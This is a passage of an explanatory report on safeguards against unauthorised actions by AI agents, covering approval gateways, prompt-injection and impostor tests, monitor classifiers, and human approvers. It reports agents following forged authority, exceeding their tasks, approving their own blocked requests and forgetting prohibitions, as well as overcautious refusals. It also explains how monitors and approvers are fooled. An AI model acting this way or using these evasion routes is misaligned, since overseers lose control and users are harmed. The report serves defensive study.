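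The guarantee holds only if the checker receives accurate data and every consequential action passes through it. The gateway and the local service had to meet the same conditions on the laptop.

### Human attention, code and policy

No proof shows that Dana pays attention when approving a request. Kodathala and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, and Breckenridge and colleagues exclude the question of whether people approve requests without reading them. If Dana signs a card for the whole finance department without reading it, the signature is still valid, and the gateway correctly turns off encryption on every laptop listed.

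A proof about a model can also miss errors in the code. ASU's gateway is about 5,600 lines of Python, which Tamarin did not check. One assumption in the model is that two different actions never produce the same card. The software has an automated test for this, but it can try only some of the possible actions.

Proofs written in Lean can come closer to the running program. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves properties of the same functions that check an agent's calls. The proofs still rely on the Lean compiler and on the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to those functions. The system's separation between the agent and the policy also doesn't hold if the agent can run arbitrary Python in the same process, so an IT support agent that writes its own scripts would need stronger isolation.

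*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists other omissions from a Lean model of authorisation, including cryptographic implementations, crash recovery and whether the approval service keeps its records correctly. If the company restores the gateway from yesterday's backup after a crash, an approval used this morning may appear unused and could be used again. If the suspected weakness in P-256 turns out to be practical to exploit, an attacker could forge signatures, which all of these models treat as impossible.

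A perfectly enforced policy may also permit too much, sometimes because of a change that looks harmless. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example with two permissions, one to delete file B once and another to delete file A once. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, the agent can delete A twice by using both permissions. If it deletes A first and the system counts that deletion against the widened permission, the agent can no longer delete B, so a legitimate task fails.

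Their software can check whether a proposed policy change would stop a legitimate task from working. They wrote 51 changes, of which 21 kept every legitimate task working, and the software certified those 21 and none of the other 30. But a change can pass this test and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two breaks no existing task but allows a second approved send. The software checks that an approval exists and is unused, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. It also can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. In one version of the report example, the policy allowed only public information to go to Alice but didn't require it to come from the report, so the agent could send her unrelated public text.

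## Tests of models as the barrier against unauthorised actions

The proofs about ASU treat the agent as an attacker, so they hold however badly its model behaves. If a company has no such gateway, an unauthorised change goes ahead unless the model refuses to make it or a second model blocks it. How often these safeguards work depends on what has gone wrong. An agent may follow text that an attacker planted, or act on a false claim about who is asking or who has approved the change. Even without an attacker, it may do more than the task requires, or lose track of a rule during a long session.

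### Following planted text

The most encouraging results concern prompt injection and come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each containing planted text meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing a password. It ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model and setting.

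Both products have a setting that reviews the agent's actions automatically before they run. Anthropic calls it auto mode, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also tested the models without these reviews.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Latest Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
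| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves therefore stopped nearly all the attempts, and two successes are too few to show how much auto mode added. Auto-review clearly reduced the successes with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 137 to 42.

The comparison between the two companies is less certain. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. But GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, and the attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test.

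Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios, each run ten times. If 4% of all attacks of this kind worked every time, a random set of 72 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

A real attacker can usually try more than once. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from a test that allows up to 15 attempts, which The Decoder attributes to the security company Gray Swan. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, those rates rose to 2.0% and 5.5%, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 was ten times its single-attempt rate, though slightly below the 3% or so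 expected if the attempts were independent.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. An IT support agent that reads tickets and log files is exposed mainly to indirect attacks.

These are low rates by the standards of early 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a task that involved operating a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in a later test of 129 browser scenarios, although The Decoder notes that this was only with auto mode's safeguards on. The tests differ too much to give a rate of progress, but Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.8 and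 Opus 5 come from the same test and also indicate improvement.

### Believing a false claim of identity or approval

The message about Dana claims that somebody has given permission, but it contains no hidden command. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested 46 models on claims like this. Each model managed files and had two records in its memory, a genuine instruction to preserve a folder and a forged claim of authority to delete it. The Claude models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials, while GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the delete tool in all 150 of theirs. The forged authority doesn't fully explain these results, because without it GPT-5.1 still deleted in 36% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62%.

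Clear instructions probably help. When Leong forbade deletion outright and used newly written attacks, 15 models deleted in only 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%), and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those. Because the attacks changed along with the instructions, the instructions may not fully explain the low rate. A model that resists one kind of forgery may also not resist another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every explicit claim of authority, but text that Leong constructed differently succeeded against it in 69.3% of trials.

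One of Leong's smaller experiments is especially close to Dana's case. A user asked an assistant with read-only access to delete something. When the assistant's memory contained an unsupported note that its permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini made the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. When the note instead gave a practical reason for the deletion, none of the three models deleted anything.

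An impostor can also supply forged evidence. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as personal assistants. Another model impersonated people in the user's life, such as a spouse, and backed up its stories with forged documents, images and websites. Over 608 tasks, the impostor obtained money or sensitive information in 7.1% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, the most resistant model, and 34.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the least resistant. But Opus 5 was also overly cautious, refusing 32.1% of a separate set of 84 legitimate requests.

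He and colleagues also added explicit safety rules to GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions. On the Chinese-language tasks, the attack success rate fell from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of forgeries that the model failed to recognise rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The model became less likely to act, but it did not get better at detecting the deception.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of live agents, found that an identity check may not carry over from one conversation to the next. In one case, an agent caught someone using its owner's name in a channel where it could compare the account's identifier. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion, so it accepted the impostor and gave them administrative access. A sign-in service would have returned the same result in both channels.

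### Doing more than the task requires

An IT support agent asked to free up space on LT-0417 might delete the only copy of somebody's credentials along with the temporary files. This can happen without an attack, even when the agent completes the task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks with traps of this kind and ran four coding agents on them about 7,500 times. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which acted without asking, exceeded the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asked before continuing, exceeded it in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on which product ran it.

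In one set of paired tasks, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but did so 17.1% of the time when the request left this out.

*SNARE* (2026), a second test, searches for situations likely to provoke this behaviour, so its rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Agents took unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of its harmless tasks, and the rate ranged from 4.80% to 57.20% across pairs of agent and model. The highest rate came from OpenHands running the model GLM-5, although OpenHands was the most cautious product in the test by Qu and colleagues. A company therefore can't rely on a product's results with one model to predict its behaviour with another.

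An agent that exceeds its task may also remove the limit in its way. Breckenridge and colleagues gave ten models a task that a spending limit blocked, and access to the channel that carried the approval codes. Nine models approved their own request in at least one of 20 runs. Only Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in the Trajectory Labs test, never did.

### Losing a rule in a long session

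An agent that works for hours builds up a long history of messages and tool results, and the company's rules are a small part of it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grows, but keep following requirements. A model that refused a forbidden action on the first turn carried it out by turn 11, although nobody had pressured it.

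For the IT support agent, "log every change" is a requirement and "never turn off encryption without approval" is a prohibition. At turn 25, the agent might still log every change but no longer follow the prohibition, so an auditor who checked only the logs would see nothing wrong. Gamage tested harmless stand-ins for security rules, and it is not yet known how quickly agents stop following real ones.

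A rule can also disappear from the text. When the history gets too long, many agents use compaction, which replaces it with a shorter version. *Governance Decay* (2026) traces lost safety rules to this step and finds that pinning the rules, so that compaction can't remove them, restores their effect. It also warns that an attacker may be able to make the shorter version omit a rule.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of a shorter history from the effect of a missing rule. No model lost control with the full history, or with a compacted version that kept the limits on its authority. Failures rose substantially only when the compacted version left those limits out. These results make length look less harmful than Gamage's do, but both support reinserting the rules into the model's input at intervals. A rule in the gateway's policy file doesn't need reinserting, because it was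 never part of the history.

Summaries can also unintentionally remove the warning that an approval is unverified. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested models acting as safety monitors on 40 risky actions, each with a note claiming that the action was authorised. When the note was labelled "unverified", Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions and Qwen2.5-14B approved 9%. Without the label, they approved 60% and 98% respectively. After one model had summarised the labelled notes and another had stored them in shortened form, three monitors approved between 57% and 81% of the actions.

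So "someone says Dana approved this, not confirmed" can reach the monitor as "Dana approved this". Keeping the "not confirmed" label doesn't fully solve the problem, because with it Qwen2.5-14B also refused all 16 harmless requests. Most of Hu's monitors were small models that anyone can download. Larger ones may do better, but two hosted models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also approved far more requests without the label.

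### A second model as the gatekeeper

If the agent's own refusals aren't reliable enough, a company can have another model review each action. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reviewers respond to permission or only to how dangerous an action looks, by presenting the same operation with and without valid permission. Two of eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly, but another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

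The best reviewer made 11 mistakes on a further 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control rules, and only one was a wrongful approval. Adding a second reviewer prevented that approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues took the correct answers from policy engines, which are ordinary programs that apply written rules. If a company can express a rule in that form, the engine already applies it correctly, so a model can at best match it. The reviewers also had an easier job than the IT support agent, because each case included the record of permission and they didn't have to work out whether it was genuine.

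Claude Code's auto mode has to infer permission from a conversation, which is harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. A probe scans the results that tools return, such as web pages and files. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads it.
2. Fixed rules allow some tool calls without review, mainly those that only read data or edit files inside the project.
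3. Other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which in the original version was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier examines the call again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in a person.

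The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier's decision, much as ASU keeps them out of the trusted part of the approval card. It also removes tool results, because injected text usually arrives there. This protects the classifier from a forged approval in a web page, but the classifier still treats the user's messages as the source of authority and has no independent way to detect an impostor who can write as the user.

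### How often auto mode misses

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than the user had authorised. It let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The quick answer alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

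In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a destructive command the user had never mentioned. A signed action descriptor removes the need for this particular judgement. Anthropic writes that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, although its later study of 1,053 testers raises doubts about how careful people are.

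The miss rate can be much higher if requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode tasks in which the goal was clear but the request left open which systems the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. This was partly because 36.8% of all the changes that agents made were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. That falls short of Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did review, and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of tasks. An employee who asks an agent to fix a slow laptop is vague in much the same way, so the higher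 figure shouldn't be dismissed as artificial.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, though it now missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

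Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes some remaining problems. It is unclear what counts as a user's authorisation when a task runs for days. A monitor also needs enough context to judge an action, but giving it more makes it easier to reach with injected text. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions such as sending secrets outside the company that the classifier should never approve, but the classifier still has to recognise them.

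### An attacker who adapts

On 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the score of zero, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Willison (2026), Rehberger said it worked 80% of the time. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, lists three successes in five runs for the main version of the attack. Two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five runs and four of five runs. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the attack works.

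As Crosley points out, this doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. When Anthropic first published that result, Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

Models have become good enough at refusing malicious instructions to change which attackers a company needs to worry about most. An attacker who plants the same text on thousands of web pages now has little chance against the best models. But a thief who wants to turn off encryption on one particular laptop can buy the same product the company uses, experiment in private until an attack works, and then use that attack on the company once. An average success rate for attacks that other people tuned against an older model is a poor estimate of that thief's chances. The average may also go out of date without the company noticing,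 since Leong found that the success rate of a fixed attack on the same named model could differ between testing periods.

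## Tests of approval checks outside the model

An attacker who succeeds against the model still has to get past the gateway and the approver, if the company has them. Kodathala and colleagues tested how often attackers would get past these checks with ASU. They assumed the attacker already controlled the agent, so their results don't depend on how well any model refuses.

### The design of the ASU tests

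Kodathala and colleagues built nine approval modes into the same gateway so that differences in results would come from the approval method and not from unrelated code. One mode requires no approval. Others require a "yes" in the agent's chat, a tap on a card the agent wrote, approval of the whole session, a one-time code, or a signature on a card that shows only the payee and the amount. A seventh shows the full trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The last two are ASU and ASU without the box for the agent's explanation.

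The researchers wrote 28 scripted scenarios, such as replacing an approved action or sending a flood of requests, and ran 27,108 trials across the modes. They also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant text to divert an agent from office tasks such as paying a bill. The test program replayed the benchmark's reference calls instead of running a live agent. For each of 609 pairs of task and attack, it inserted the attacker's calls before the last important step of the user's task. An attack counted as successful only if a ledger in the simulated systems showed its effect, whatever the agent reported.

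No people took part either. Programs played the approver, in five versions:

- The exact approver compares the whole display with the one that the user's task should have produced. It never makes a mistake, so its results are a best case.
- The fallible approver reads only the main fields and overlooks differences at set rates, such as 20% for a changed name before the @ in an email address and 5% for a plainly different web host.
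- The careless approver agrees without reading 30% of the time.
- The tiring approver becomes more likely to agree with every card in a session.
- The trusting approver decides from the agent's own words whenever they are visible.

All of these error rates are assumptions. The tests can show what happens if Dana overlooks one changed address in five, but they can't measure how often she would overlook one.

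### Changes after approval

Some attacks begin after the approver has agreed. The agent might replace the arguments, use one approval twice, apply a standing grant to a new recipient, or make an approved file name point to a different file. With the fallible approver, all four attacks succeeded every time when one approval covered a whole session, and none succeeded against ASU. A one-time code, which isn't tied to any action, didn't prevent replaced arguments or the redirected file name.

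This result was predictable because ASU runs only the descriptor it stored. The trials are still useful because they ran the actual Python code, while Tamarin checked a model of the gateway. But each combination had at most 20 trials, so most of the confidence has to come from the design and the proof.

The other modes that tied approval to the exact action let through 20% of the attempts to reach a new recipient. These modes had no standing grants, so each attempt produced an ordinary approval card, and the fallible approver missed the new address at the assumed error rate.

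### Who writes the approval card

Running exactly what Dana approved is little help if she approved the wrong action. In the AgentDojo tests, Kodathala and colleagues therefore had the agent describe the step the user expected while requesting the attacker's action. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Approval method | Exact approver | Trusting approver |
|---|---|---|
| Card in the agent's words | 54% | 54% |
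| One-time code | 54% | 54% |
| Signed card with payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card on the agent's computer | 3% | 54% |
| ASU | 3% | 54% |
| ASU without the agent's explanation | 3% | 5% |

The trusted card made a large difference to an approver who compared it with the task, and none at all to one who went by the agent's explanation. The remaining 3% consisted entirely of actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 11%, partly because the 609 pairs share only 26 attack goals.)

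Removing the explanation box protected even the trusting approver. A company that doubts its staff read carefully should probably leave the box out, though Dana would then have to check the ticket for the reason for the repair.

Showing only part of the action also let more attacks through. In tests with a truthful agent and the fallible approver, 20% of attacks succeeded when the card showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The short card did not show an injected email's subject or its extra recipient.

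The exact approver also had a reliable statement of what the user wanted, which Dana may lack. If she learns about the repair only from the agent, the agent can lie about both the task and the action so that the two match. The request on the card should therefore come from an authenticated ticket.

### Language models as approvers

Some products, such as Claude Code in auto mode, already send approval requests to a model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine vendors the user's original request and asked them to judge 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model saw every action as the agent's description, as the trusted card, and as the card without the explanation. The 6,120 decisions cost less than nine dollars in total.

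In one test, the user had asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a blind copy to another address. All 15 models approved the action when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. Across all the harmful actions, the card raised the refusal rate from 30% to 98%. The worst model with the card refused 90% of these actions, while the best model with only the description refused 52%, so better information mattered more than a better model.

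The card also led the models to refuse harmless requests. They refused none when judging from the description but 16% when judging from the card, and one model refused 39%. Most of these refusals occurred because the testers had used labels such as "report placeholder" in place of real message text, and the models objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of a report. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. The labels can't explain the refusals of harmful actions, since the models would have caught 92% even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

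Small, plausible substitutions were the hardest to catch; 88% were refused. They included an account number with two digits swapped, the same kind of error as LT-0471 for LT-0417.

Unlike the trusting approver, the models relied little on the agent's explanation when they could see the card. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

These figures come from 34 hand-built examples, and nobody adapted the attacks to fool a particular model. A company could reasonably use a model to reject requests that obviously don't match the task before they reach Dana's phone. But passing this check can't replace Dana's approval, because it shows only that the request looked consistent with the task.

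### The second device

The trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as ASU in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The three exceptions came from standing grants, which the on-computer mode didn't offer. ASU's grant lowered one attack's success rate from 20% to 0% with the fallible approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with the careless approver, because one careless "yes" also covered the later actions.

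The phone brought no measurable benefit, but these tests could not have revealed one, because no trial let the agent change what the computer's screen shows or press the button itself. Those are the cases where a separate phone helps. Kodathala and colleagues instead base their case for the phone on their threat model and proofs. They argue that it keeps the decision out of reach of code that has taken over the agent's computer and leaves a signature that an outsider can check. An IT support agent may well have rights over the computer that would show the card, so the phone is probably worth having for that agent.

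### Floods and actions the policy allows

In the flooding scenario, the agent sent up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits on requests, the fallible approver always approved at least one. With ASU's limits, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials.

Much of that figure follows from the error rate assumed for the approver. ASU locks out a requester after three denials, which leaves the agent about three chances. If the approver wrongly accepts one card in five, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The limits reduce the number of chances, but the remaining risk depends on how often the approver errs. The measured rates are also imprecise because each setting had only 20 trials. The 95% interval for the standard policy runs from 39% to 78%.

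An approval system also can't stop an action that never needs approval. In one scenario, the agent split a large payment into ten small ones, each below the amount that triggers a card. This always worked when the policy had no limit on the total and never worked when it had one. In another scenario, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to save something to its memory, and the policy accepted the claim.

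Asking about more actions may tire the approver, so it isn't a complete solution. Kodathala and colleagues tested different policies with the tiring approver. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when ASU asked about every action, 62% when it asked about none, and 31% when it asked only about payments and new payees. Most of the successes under that last policy were actions it allowed without a card. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company can't use these numbers to decide how many cards to send.

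### Outside enforcement without signatures

Several other groups have tested outside checks with live models but without signed approvals. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that compares every tool call with written rules about tools and their arguments. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then determines whether each change would give the agent more power. If it would, the change needs approval.

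On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the testers approved every expansion automatically. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks, and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions. When a reviewer checked the rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness.

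An expansion of the agent's powers would be a natural time to require a signature. Dana would approve a new power once, when the agent first needed it, and the software would check later calls. As with a standing grant, one mistaken approval could then permit many actions.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a program with all the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. The software then runs the program as written. A sentence planted in a support ticket can change the data that passes through the program, but it can't add a step.

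In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared both designs with their own on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. Kairos runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine. It uses rules to decide most actions immediately. It holds back doubtful actions while the agent continues on a temporary copy, and a second language model decides on them before they become irreversible.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
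|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Progent's attack rate in this test is more than ten times the rate in its own paper. The two tests used different agent models and different software, so the figures could both be correct. But designers know how to get the best results from their own system, and Kairos also did best in a test its designers ran. The same caution applies to ASU, because nobody outside the project appears to have evaluated it.

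Kairos also tests a model as the decision-maker under harder conditions. When an automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Most successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The deciding model then treated the document's instructions as the user's own, which is the same mistake as accepting a message about Dana as a message from her. Hempel and colleagues note that an attacker who knew the system could probably do better.

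### Gaps in the rules

Enforcement outside the model can apply only the rules it has been given. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also tested a fully compromised agent on 609 AgentDojo pairs, and 18 attacks (3%) succeeded, four of them because a rule was missing.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into checks on tool calls. In the banking and messaging tasks, none of the malicious calls that the benchmark counts ran. In the travel tasks, one agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. In banking, injected payments could still go to payees the user already knew. Dana might notice such a payment on an approval card, but she would see the card only if the policy required approval.

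A company can also create gaps in its protection by linking several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed even when CaMeL protects each agent separately. The first agent correctly treats a web page as data, but then pastes some of it into its instructions to a second agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when it protected each agent separately. None succeeded when the software also kept instructions and data apart in messages between agents.

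With no defence, the strongest models resisted nearly every attack on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 and Claude Fable 5 failed on 1.5%, which leaves almost no room for an outside check to improve their scores. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general resistance, because people who adapt their attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

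### The cost in completed tasks

In Hempel and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent, even though AgentDojo is a fairly easy test. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Repairs are often less predictable. For example, the technician might ask the agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent might learn that it has to replace a driver only after reading a log. If the agent has to settle its plan before it reads the log, the plan may not include that step.

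Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan, and tested existing defences on them with four models. The agents completed 10% to 60% of the tasks without a defence, none with CaMeL, 3% to 25% with Progent, and 12% to 37% with DRIFT, which makes an initial plan but can revise it. *DRIFT* (2025) had reported the same pattern on six AgentDojo tasks of this kind, where the agent completed none with CaMeL and about 70% as many with DRIFT as without a defence. Kairos did much better on AgentDyn in its designers' tests, completing 51.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence. Under attack, however, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% without a defence.

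Rules about where data comes from can be just as restrictive. In *SPA* (2026), such rules stopped the few attacks that still succeeded, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The software usually stopped because the agent tried to pass data it had read to a sensitive tool. An IT agent does this whenever it copies a laptop's number from a ticket into such a tool.

The loss is also large for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as an agent might when using a management console. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to these agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could use a fake button to make the agent follow the wrong branch.

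CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for better models. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues on industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of these tests also had no person to approve a blocked action. Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, and Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without human intervention. This allows a fair comparison between defences, but it counts a task as failed even if one approval would have let the agent finish it. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every doubtful action instead of passing it to the second model, the attack rate barely changed, but completed tasks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. Many of the refused actions were therefore legitimate, and a signed system would have sent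 them to Dana as cards.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier evaluations found performance losses of up to 30% because they allowed the protected agent no approvals and compared it with an agent that, in practice, would have needed many. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals instead. Compared with asking about every consequential action, rules about the source of data reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. An agent that knew the rules and planned around them reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

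Part of that saving comes from asking the user to judge the source of the instructions instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once. This is convenient, but it demands more attention from the user, who has to notice one harmful job among ten before the agent has turned it into a specific action.

### The cost in time

The software itself adds very little delay. On a laptop, ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. Its second model added more overhead, increasing the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% on harmless tasks and 33.6% under attack. CaMeL needs two to three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, according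 to figures that Hempel and colleagues quote from its designers.

Waiting for a person will usually take far longer. On AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, ASU showed an average of 0.75 approval cards per task and blocked none of the work, but the simulated approvers answered immediately. Kodathala and colleagues left human decision time out of their measurements, and Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals without timing them. These results therefore don't include the technician's wait when a card sits on Dana's phone through a two-hour meeting.

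## How well people review what they are asked to approve

In the ASU tests, Kodathala and colleagues set the simulated approvers to overlook a changed email address one time in five. Experiments with real people give a better idea of how often approvers miss things, and most found miss rates higher than one in five. None of these experiments tested rare, signed approvals by staff like Dana, so the results may not hold for those approvals.

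### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest of these experiments. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they approved or refused an agent's requests to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

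Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more earlier requests, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may have caused the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The later group may include more people who click through requests without reading them, since they reach the fiftieth request sooner. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so later tiredness can't explain most of the misses.

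If Dana did no better than these testers, she would sign about 86% of harmful cards. She might do better, because the testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose. They saw the dangerous command among routine requests, whereas Dana might see a few cards a week, each of which puts her name on the record. They also had to interpret a command, which is harder than reading a card that states the setting, the laptop and the duration. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work. With a sample this large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is how closely the test resembles an approver's job.

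Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. It did not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in these sessions, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The use of clearly dangerous commands also favored the classifier, which misses far more when the user's request is vague. The size of the gap between the testers and the classifier is therefore uncertain, but the testers' 13.6% is a poor score regardless of how the classifier did.

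### Approval records from everyday use

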